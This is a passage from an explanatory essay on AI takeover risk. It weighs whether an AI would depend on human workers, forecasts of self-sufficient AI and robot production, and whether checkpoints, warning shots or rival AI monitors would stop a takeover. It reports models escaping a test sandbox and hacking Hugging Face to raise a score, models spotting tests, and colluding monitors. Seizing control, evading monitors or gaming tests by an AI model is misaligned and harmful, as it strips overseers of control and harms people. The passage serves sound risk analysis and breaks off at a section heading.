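The dependence argument cannot cover an AI that is wrong about its own abilities, because the AI will act on what it believes it needs, even if that belief is false. One LessWrong commenter compares this case to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone set up in 2023 and told to destroy humanity. The successor acts the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and hacks or tricks its way into control of a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, with dire results for people. Later, it needs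 maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but nobody is there to answer and the phones no longer work.

Another commenter replies that an AI capable of killing everyone in an instant would already have made itself independent, and would be unlikely to make such an obvious mistake. That is plausible for an AI that is good at everything, but the same commenter admits that AI systems so far have been superhuman in narrow areas while failing in very inhuman ways. *Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that an AI might be able to attempt a takeover while still worse than people at many kinds of thinking. A model that talks itself into convenient conclusions, as Anthropic found some of its models doing, could also convince itself that it was ready to run a power grid. An AI this flawed would probably struggle to kill everyone, but its interest in surviving would not stop it from trying.

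### Needing people and being controlled by them

An AI that understood its position would keep its workforce alive. But history gives little reason to conclude, as many people do, that an AI that needs people is no threat to them. Slave owners needed slaves, and every dictator has needed farmers, clerks and soldiers.

The political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of politics on this kind of dependence. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he argued that rulers have no power of their own, because their authority, labour, skills and money all come from the society they govern. They lose these things if enough people stop cooperating. But he also noted that people had seldom acted effectively on this insight, which is one reason tyranny has lasted.

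Cotra thinks AI systems could take over and "maintain robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks." In her conversation with Lee, she imagines workers wearing cameras on their heads and taking directions from an AI through earpieces. They would need no special training, because the AI would have the expertise. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doesn't think people would put up with it, or at least hopes they wouldn't.

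The AI would control these workers, and its dependence on them could be a reason to control them more tightly. Russell's coffee robot had a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, and an AI that cannot run without its workers has a similar reason to make sure they never stop working. Its dependence therefore makes early extermination unlikely, at least if the AI judges its situation correctly, but does not rule out domination.

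AI's dependence on human workers doesn't protect everyone from being killed. Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Fifty million, for example, would be about 0.6% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. The AI would also have a reason to keep alive the people those workers need, such as farmers and doctors, but its dependence would give it no reason to spare the rest.

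Workers the AI needs might also live badly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI as bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to keep working. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster. People then receive either that minimum or what they would have if relations broke down, whichever is better for them. Mohseni proves that this can leave them worse off than before AI existed, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

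Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of all resources to live as well as before. If a tenth is enough to keep them working, the AI will give them a tenth and keep the rest. Mohseni's formula for human welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is people's share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, both were 1 and welfare was about 0.63. With *s* at 4 and *x* at 0.1, welfare is about 0.33, provided that a breakdown would leave people with even less.

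### When people could refuse

Workers have leverage over an AI that needs them only if they can refuse together. If one technician walks out of a power plant, the plant hires someone else. Mohseni proves a version of this for an AI that can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups. However badly the AI needs what they supply, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, because the others will undercut it.

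A coalition that controlled the whole supply could hold out for more, but other people might not share in the gains. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls something the AI needs, and remains better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else has to rely much earlier on the AI caring about them or on that group treating them well.

Sharp thought that refusal could bring down a government if it was widespread and people kept it up despite punishment. Such refusal usually requires organisations that can act independently of the ruler, such as religious groups, trades and local governments. Without them, he wrote, people "can be dealt with one by one."

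In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Martin (1989) thinks Sharp's theory leaves out much of what makes it difficult to refuse to cooperate with a ruler. Workers may be divided by pay, status or ethnicity, and a ruler can buy the loyalty of some of them with favours. Newspapers and broadcasters may spread disinformation about a strike. Employers can usually find new workers. Martin also points out that a system can exploit people while giving them better lives than their parents had. An AI that paid its workers well might therefore face little resistance, even if they had no say in how it ruled.

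An AI would also lack one of the main weaknesses of the rulers Sharp describes, who need police and soldiers to punish disobedience and can lose power if those forces mutiny. Carlsmith expects automated weapons, drones and factories to be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human staff, so an AI might still need miners after it had stopped needing soldiers. An AI that ran the phone network could also monitor the organisers of a strike or cut them off. Martin notes that telephones and short-wave radio help people resist because, unlike television, they let people talk to one another.

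On the other hand, computers need constant electricity, so a few grid engineers might be able to stop an AI faster than any general strike could stop a dictator. Mohseni treats this ability to harm the AI as a second source of leverage, separate from the AI's need for labour, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise starts from a case in which people can credibly punish a superintelligence. Bales points out that even if AI would gain vast power, it doesn't follow that people would lose theirs. They might keep some by credibly threatening to cut off the AI's electricity.

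But people increasingly depend on AI too, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives this as a reason why an off switch may not be enough. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers all relied on the same AI, switching it off would hurt the people who did it, and they might hesitate for too long.

People's leverage also depends on how many of them the AI needs. Lee thinks the number will stay far above a few thousand for a long time, because jobs such as mining, logging and repairing cables must be done on site, in places all over the world. A scattered workforce is harder for an AI to coerce, although its members would also find it harder to organise. Cotra worries about the point at which AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people. It could then rely on a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors, and everyone else could no longer stop it by refusing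 to work, possibly years before it could survive without any people.

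## How long AI will need people to keep it running

AI would no longer need people once it became self-sufficient. Cotra defined this milestone in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, partly because people had begun to use "artificial general intelligence" for systems that already exist. By her definition, self-sufficient AI could keep making copies of itself indefinitely without people, using its own chips, industry and robots.

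The date matters most for extinction, since an AI could dominate people while it still needed them.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI could run every power plant, but people still did the work. If all those people died, the AI might not be able to build robots in time to save the grid. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI becoming able to do such work and actually doing it. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

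### What AI would have to do for itself

Cotra's list of the necessary work starts with repairs and gets harder:

- **Staying on.** Robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them.
- **Making more chips.** They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light.
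- **Expanding.** They would have to construct new data centres, power sources and robots.
- **Lasting.** Over longer periods, the AI would have to replace materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from its own factories, and protect itself from geomagnetic storms.

At first, the AI could run more copies of itself without new hardware, by compressing itself into smaller models or writing more efficient code. Cotra expects those efficiency gains to run out, after which growth would require more chips.

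A simple calculation shows how long the existing chips would last. AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years for a chip's working life suggests that about a sixth fail each year. If that rate applies to chips of every age, and nobody makes new ones, the share still working after 10 years is:

(5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

So about 16% would remain. If every chip instead lasted exactly six years, none would be left after ten, while gentle use and good cooling could preserve more than 16%. But an AI that relied on the public grid would lose electricity long before it ran short of chips, probably within days or weeks of the last engineer's death.

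### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Industries will not go from needing people to not needing them in one step. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen to a sector's output if its people or its machines disappeared:

- **Adequacy.** Without people, machines could still produce something, however slowly.
- **Parity.** Losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people.
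- **Supremacy.** Output would rise if people stopped taking part.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because without people the tractors would stand still and yields would fall by 100%. Cotra guesses that yields would also fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each make the other more productive.

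AI has reached supremacy in chess. A computer working alone now beats a team of a person and a computer, unless the person accepts every move the computer suggests, in which case the person contributes nothing.

Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would not have been shocked if it was already there. She expected it to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

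Cotra expects AI to automate research first and production afterwards. She expects the AI systems that emerge from automated research to learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. The main remaining tasks would be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, she gave rough dates. In the early 2030s, AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any task they can do remotely by computer. Perhaps a year or two after that, it could control enough machinery to gather raw materials and to run and repair the chip factories.

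AI has reached adequacy in production once it can keep itself running without people, even if it is far less productive than today's industry. Supremacy in production is a much more extreme condition. Cotra thinks that by the time AI reached it, every country would depend on an automated military and AI could easily take over the world.

### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 conversation, Cotra told Lee she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. In January she had written that it might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

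Lee bases his forecast on years of reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not that common. They needed no major breakthrough, so he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held them back. He learned a similar lesson from driverless cars. When Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

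Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She and Lee agree that AI might soon have most of the necessary intelligence, but disagree more about how quickly AI could use it to act in the physical world.

### Hands, brains and repairs

Neither of them thinks today's humanoid robots are very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. If so, better AI could make existing robot bodies useful fairly quickly.

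Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions, and picking up something fragile takes exactly the right amount of force. Dancing is hard for many people but comparatively easy for robots, so an impressive dance is weak evidence that a robot could repair a pump.

Factory trials give some support to each view. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a report from a German institute that studies China, finds that Chinese humanoids struggle to assemble cables and insert small parts. It also quotes the founder of UBTECH, a leading maker, as saying that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. But Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that taps a hole in a seat-belt part in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker.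 In another trial, its maker says, the same model completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error.

These are single, repetitive jobs. Aitu, which makes sewing robots, told Xinhua that its machines separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, for one type of fabric and one kind of product. Someone still has to deal with the other 3%, and Aitu's general manager said that humanoids cannot yet run a whole production process without people.

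Robots' poor hands may matter less than they seem to. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, points out that good software has often compensated for limited hardware. For example, the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs, though people might first have to redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

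Reliability is harder to work around. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals from cuts. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot will cost too much to use, however good its software is. Shipment figures, the industry's usual measure of progress, don't measure reliability.

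### How fast robots could multiply

Lee expects that getting from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years. Simple arithmetic makes the lower end of that range look possible. Suppose factories build 10,000 robots in the first year. After *n* years, they will have built 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots if output doubles every year, or 10,000 × (3ⁿ − 1)/2 if it triples.

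| Time since production began | Total if output doubles yearly | Total if output triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 310,000 | 1.2 million |
| 9 years | 5.1 million | 98 million |
| 14 years | 164 million | 24 billion |

The total therefore reaches 100 million in about 14 years with doubling and about 9 with tripling. The last figure in the table amounts to roughly three robots for every living person, which illustrates that no such growth rate lasts forever.

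The calculation assumes that robots never wear out. If each lasted a year, a fleet that doubled its output annually would pass 100 million working robots only about a year later than if they never wore out, because most robots in a fast-growing fleet are new. But if each lasted a week, keeping 100 million at work would take about 5.2 billion new robots a year. So Lee's worry about repairs is decisive if robots break down weekly, but fairly minor if they last for years.

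Denain and Rivière's starting figure is realistic. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 and projects over 50,000 for the year, about three times the 2025 total.

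Other counts differ widely. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) gives an industry body's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone in the same six months. An earlier report put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400, but neither report explained how it counted them, so comparing the two could greatly exaggerate the growth. Makers' own figures at least confirm that production is well beyond the prototype stage. AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

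Few of these robots do work that would keep an AI running. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or the production of training data. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Demand for entertainment robots could level off long before anyone has built 100 million of them.

Ordinary factory robots are much more useful, but their numbers are growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. It expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. In separate figures, the federation (2026) puts the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 employees, or one for every 66. Most of these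 robots are fixed, single-purpose machines that rely on people to supply and repair them.

If humanoid robots became truly useful, demand for them would jump, but manufacturers would need time to increase production. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Even if robot makers bought the entire world supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

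Denain and Rivière expect this limit to rise. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million. If production tripled every year from 10,000 in 2025, it would reach about 2.4 million in 2030, within the range they consider achievable.

The following years would be harder. To reach a total of 100 million on schedule, factories would have to make about 66 million robots in the ninth year. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's largest, so 66 million would take about 130. The precedents for such fast growth come from wartime. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and that of tanks about 4.5-fold. However, the estimates assume that people run the factories, and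 they leave out robots building more robots, which could make later growth much faster.

Much of the dispute about manufacturing is therefore about when to start counting. If 2025 was the first year, annual doubling would produce the hundred-millionth robot in 2038, a little after Cotra's 10 years end. Lee would not start counting until someone had built a robot with roughly human abilities and durability. If that happened in 2035, the same growth would produce the hundred-millionth robot in 2048.

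### Knowledge inside the chip factories

A large fleet of robots would also have to know what to do. Lee's thought experiment about restarting the chip industry from its machines and textbooks is about tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but have never written down. He says thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

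Cotra thinks AI could acquire this knowledge in two ways. Companies could train it on the work itself, because automating scarce experts would be profitable. Or AI could become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, which would be much safer while people were still keeping the power on.

Lee doubts that the profits would be as large as she expects. He assumes that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining workers are there to repair machines, which takes rare expertise. Replacing those workers would save their salaries but might not make the factory much faster.

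Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, and suspects that the difficulty of transferring expertise limits how many get built in the United States. But if he is right about that, his objection also helps Cotra's case, because the scarcity of this expertise gives companies a strong reason to pay for copying it.

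That incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Chip factories depend on mines, transport and thousands of components, many of them too ordinary for anyone to train a specialized system to make. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. She compares them to language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because their training was broad.

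But language models could learn from an enormous supply of existing text. MERICS reports that robots need data about touch and space as well as images and language, and that such data is scarce. Companies also find the data hard to share, because their robots and software follow few common standards. Some are trying to get more data by running robots in training centres, simulating their movements or using videos of people at work. Cotra's forecast depends on these methods working well, or on AI that can learn from much less data.

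### The last one per cent

Lee thinks most companies will have little reason to remove people entirely. A simple robot bolted to a factory floor can often do 90% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, if a person sets a box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs, hire people for the rest and expand the whole operation.

An economy like this could be very productive without reaching adequacy. Suppose making a chip takes 1,000 essential steps and machines can do 990 of them. If people disappeared, the other ten steps would stop, and chip output would eventually fall to zero. So AI could automate 99% of the steps and still be less than 99% of the way to independence, since the remaining steps may be the hardest to automate.

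Cotra agrees that some tasks might need humanoid robots or something more exotic. But she expects specialised machines to eliminate many other jobs first. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people AI still needs. Such a map would also show whether any healthy adult could do the remaining jobs with instructions from an AI, or whether those jobs take years to learn.

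Lee would treat a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even ones that were not very good, as an early warning that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. The growth in humanoid numbers in 2026 is some evidence against him by this test, but he also wants to see lower costs and easier repairs. Cotra would like to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and says she would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

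### A route without humanoid robots

Cotra's forecast also allows for machines other than humanoid robots. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and existing machines to do laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria can multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If an AI could design something similar that also did useful work, it might never need 100 million humanoids.

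Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to keep itself running without people, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building one that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, hands made of living cells may have advantages, such as healing, that steel and plastic can't match. That possibility supports his doubts about humanoid robots, but it also gives a superintelligence a reason to try biology instead, as Cotra suggests.

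There is little evidence about how long this would take, because nobody has seen a superintelligence do research. It depends on how much of the delay in developing new technology comes from a lack of good ideas and how much from waiting for experiments. Greater intelligence would reduce the first kind of delay far more than the second. Cotra thinks it's hard to justify giving this route a very low probability, which is partly why her forecast is much shorter than Lee's.

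### Rebuilding from a small base

All of these estimates assume that an AI would want to keep a large industrial economy going. Some people who worry about takeover think an AI could survive with far less and rebuild the rest later. They imagine an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controlling two robots. After everyone had died, the robots could collect chips from homes and data centres and build more robots from scrap. Each additional chip and panel would support another copy of the AI.

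Sceptics reply that chips, panels and robots all come from the industry that has just collapsed. The grid would fail within days, and most computers with it. With little computing power left, the surviving AI would also be much less capable than the one that had planned the takeover. One sceptic guessed that it would take at least 300 to 3,000 years before an AI that had not automated the economy beforehand could keep producing robots, partly because people have already used up the most accessible resources.

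The failure of the grid is a strong reason to think that an AI running in ordinary data centres would need people, but not that an AI with its own solar panels would, since the panels can last for 30 years. Suppose such an AI could gather 10 million working chips, and a sixth of them failed each year. It would still have about 1.6 million after 10 years and 42,000 after 30. If each chip could run one AI at roughly human level, the equivalent of at least 42,000 engineers would have 30 years to learn how to make replacement chips.

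AIs could make chips without reproducing the modern chip industry, which companies designed for cheap mass production. They could use an older technique that draws circuits with a beam of electrons. It is too slow for that scale, but its equipment is far simpler to build than the most advanced lithography machines, and an AI that didn't have to supply customers could accept the delay.

The main uncertainty is whether a very capable AI could run on so little hardware. If it needed thousands of chips working closely together, along with fast connections and steady cooling, a few solar panels and salvaged parts would not be enough. If it could run on one chip, the AI might be able to survive without people long before robots had replaced them in the economy. It would still have to use whatever spare parts it could find to keep its first few robots working until it could make new robots.

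## Would people notice a takeover and stop it?

As long as AI runs on machines that people own and maintain, people can in principle switch it off, and many find it obvious that they would. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, responded to the idea of an AI causing human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He added that they would then turn the computers off.

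### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn remarks like Schmidt's into a full argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after development had passed several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes dangerous.
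3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore, people can prevent a superintelligence from destroying them by making the right decisions.

Among the sceptics, Steven Pinker relies on the first checkpoint, and says that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one." The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-writers rely more on the later checkpoints, arguing that an AI would need people until the economy was fully automated, and that people could change their minds many times before then.

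Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence would do little. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could probably obtain money and access that nobody meant to give it. It would also expect people to try to shut it down, and could prepare. By then, people might depend on it too heavily to want to switch it off.

This reply depends on the definition of superintelligence. It is weaker if the AI beats people at science or strategy but is no better than they are at persuasion, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an AI more capable than that.

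Swoboda and colleagues think people have a better chance of stopping a takeover when they decide whether to build a superintelligence, but they would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to prevent anyone from doing so. New models have had abilities that their developers didn't predict, and the tools for studying a model's inner workings sometimes produce explanations that look right but are misleading. Cooperation has a poor record too. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, and no leading company did.

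The argument also shows only that people can prevent a catastrophe, not how likely they are to do it. Five checkpoints provide less protection than they seem to if the same problem, such as competition between companies, would lead people to make the wrong decision at all of them.

### Would a weaker AI try first and fail?

Some sceptics expect a failed takeover attempt, which would be a much clearer signal than a checkpoint. They point out that a takeover requires an AI that both wants control and is able to get it. If developers first build one that wants control but is too weak to get it, it may attack and lose. People would learn from this "warning shot" which plans to watch for, and it would bring money and researchers into AI safety. The next attempt would then be less likely to succeed.

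There are reasons to expect an AI to attack too early. All complex software has bugs, and an AI is especially likely to misjudge a task that nobody trained it for, such as conquering the world. It may also attack early because it expects a newer AI with different goals to overtake it if it waits. Even if it waits, a plan that depends on new technology would probably require experiments, because nobody can calculate exactly how complicated physical systems will behave. Those experiments would take time, and people might notice them.

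An AI that understands its own weakness has a reason to behave well until it can win. Similarly, people who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid attacking it alone, and a country can go from peace to civil war quickly once enough of them see a chance of success. A failed takeover attempt that alerts people requires an AI that can plan a takeover but misjudges its chances, and some critics think few systems will fit that description.

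A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose developers build five generations of AI that want control but can't get it, before they build one that can. Each generation has a 20% chance of attacking too early, and people respond to any given attack well enough to prevent a later takeover half the time. Each generation then has a 10% chance of saving humanity in this way, and the chance that at least one of them does is:

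1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If the systems judge their own strength better, and attack too early only 2% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 people could see how the world responds to something like a warning shot. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test. They broke into its systems and took information that helped them get a higher score.

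Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. It announced the attack on July 16, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors its internal coding agents but evaluates models on a separate system that it does not monitor by default.

OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the public. Laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. European rules have important limits too, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The paper cites two other incidents, from May and June 2026, that came to light only later, so the public couldn't respond when they happened.

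Even after the disclosure, observers disagreed about whether the incident was a warning. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" (Muncaster, *OpenAI*, 2026). Nate Soares, who wants a halt to more capable AI, concluded that nobody should make the models smarter (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). In the same report, the computer scientist John Thickstun said that models capable of attacks can also strengthen defences, and that frightening stories help OpenAI raise money because investors take danger as a sign of power. The security expert Alan Woodward denied that the agent had run amok, saying "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

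The argument was still going on three months later. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, wrote that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that commentators had panicked because they trusted the company's account. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, lists the attack among the causes of a surge of concern about safety in September, and counts at least one such surge a year since the 2023 letter. But that same September, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins the race for "super intelligence" wins.

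Woodward is right that the attack was not a failed takeover, since the models were trying to cheat on a test. That makes it weak evidence about what an AI seeking control would do, though it is better evidence about how people would respond. The agents worked over a weekend, which suggests to Booth that OpenAI took some time to notice and stop them. Once the attack was public, observers disagreed about what it meant, and they might disagree just as much about evidence left by an AI that really was seeking control.

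The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a remedy borrowed from intelligence agencies, where analysts choose warning signs in advance and then monitor them. This would make it harder for officials to explain away an event after it happened, although they would still have to act on it.

### Power that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can control how they use AI, and that this protects them more reliably than alarm does. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that a capable AI becomes powerful only when people put it to use.

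They also expect this to take decades. Factories had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. AI seemed to be following the same pattern in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

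Narayanan and Kapoor believe this caution would filter out dangerous systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

That works well against an AI that misunderstands instructions, but less well against one that behaves because it knows people are still deciding whether to trust it. Current models can often tell when someone is testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They can also borrow safeguards from older fields, such as giving each system only the access it needs, or installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

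They also disagree with Swoboda and colleagues about persuasion. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a superintelligence would find it much harder to persuade its guards to let it out. But it might not need to, because it could get help by paying people for ordinary work, which they wouldn't see as acting against their interests.

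The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs a separate analysis. This leaves a significant gap in any argument that relies on the essay to show a takeover is unlikely, because control of weapons is one of the checkpoints.

### What they say now, and how fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs but does not slow down an attacker, who has no need to wait for organisations to change. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI that acts without permission, such as OpenAI's models, which didn't need Hugging Face to adopt them before they could affect it.

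For this kind of danger, they rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For example, they want schools, hospitals and power grids to use AI to find their own weaknesses, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders better. They prefer this to restricting who can have powerful models, because they think competitors would catch up within months. But they admit that governments have so far done little to build it.

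In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that how fast people and organisations change will limit the effects. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

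Economic figures from 2026 fit the prediction of slow change. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that growth in the United States was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

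These figures are also a poor measure of how much an AI could do if it misbehaved. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on where people deploy a system, what resources it can reach and what they permit it to do. By these standards, a single agent with access to an AI company's servers may matter more than a million chatbots that help with homework.

The evidence from 2026 about access is less reassuring, because AI companies don't wait decades to adopt their own products. The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different internal deployment after a model left its sandbox. Booth describes a similar case at Anthropic and reports that no laws governed the security of such internal deployments. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories gives people time to prepare for changes in the economy, but the most capable models can reach sensitive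 systems before the public knows the models exist.

### Would AI systems keep one another in check?

Some people who accept all this still expect no single AI to take control, because many companies and governments will have AI of their own. If one system tried, the others could detect the attempt and help people fight back. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would also be an enemy of one that wants to fill it with staplers, so each would have a reason to expose the other's plans.

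The reply begins with a thought experiment about how strong AI systems would be if they acted together. In it, another planet has a population of highly skilled people, about as large as ours and growing fast. They want to bring down our civilisation but can reach us only through the internet. Most of us would be worried, even if none of them was a genius.

AI could reach such numbers quickly because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. By one rough calculation, which assumes that AI with human-level skills arrives around 2036, the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. The number of copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, even before they earned money to rent more computers.

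The comparison makes a good case that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent or having a body. But people could at first cut off AI's electricity, which they could not do to another planet. The comparison also assumes that the whole population wants the same thing, which people who trust in a balance of power deny.

Rivalry between AI systems wouldn't necessarily help people, though. The paperclip maker and the stapler maker might both prefer a world in which people could not switch them off, and cooperate until they had achieved it. Many of the systems might also be copies of one model, with the same goals and flaws.

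Suppose five AI monitors watch a powerful system, and each would miss an attempted takeover 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all five share the system's goals and keep quiet, the chance that none of them reports it rises to just over 10%. Adding a hundred more monitors of the same kind would barely reduce that.

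People could lower this risk by using monitors that differ from the system they watch. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. A simple monitor is less likely to have plans of its own, but it may understand less of the other system's behavior.

### Control that people give away

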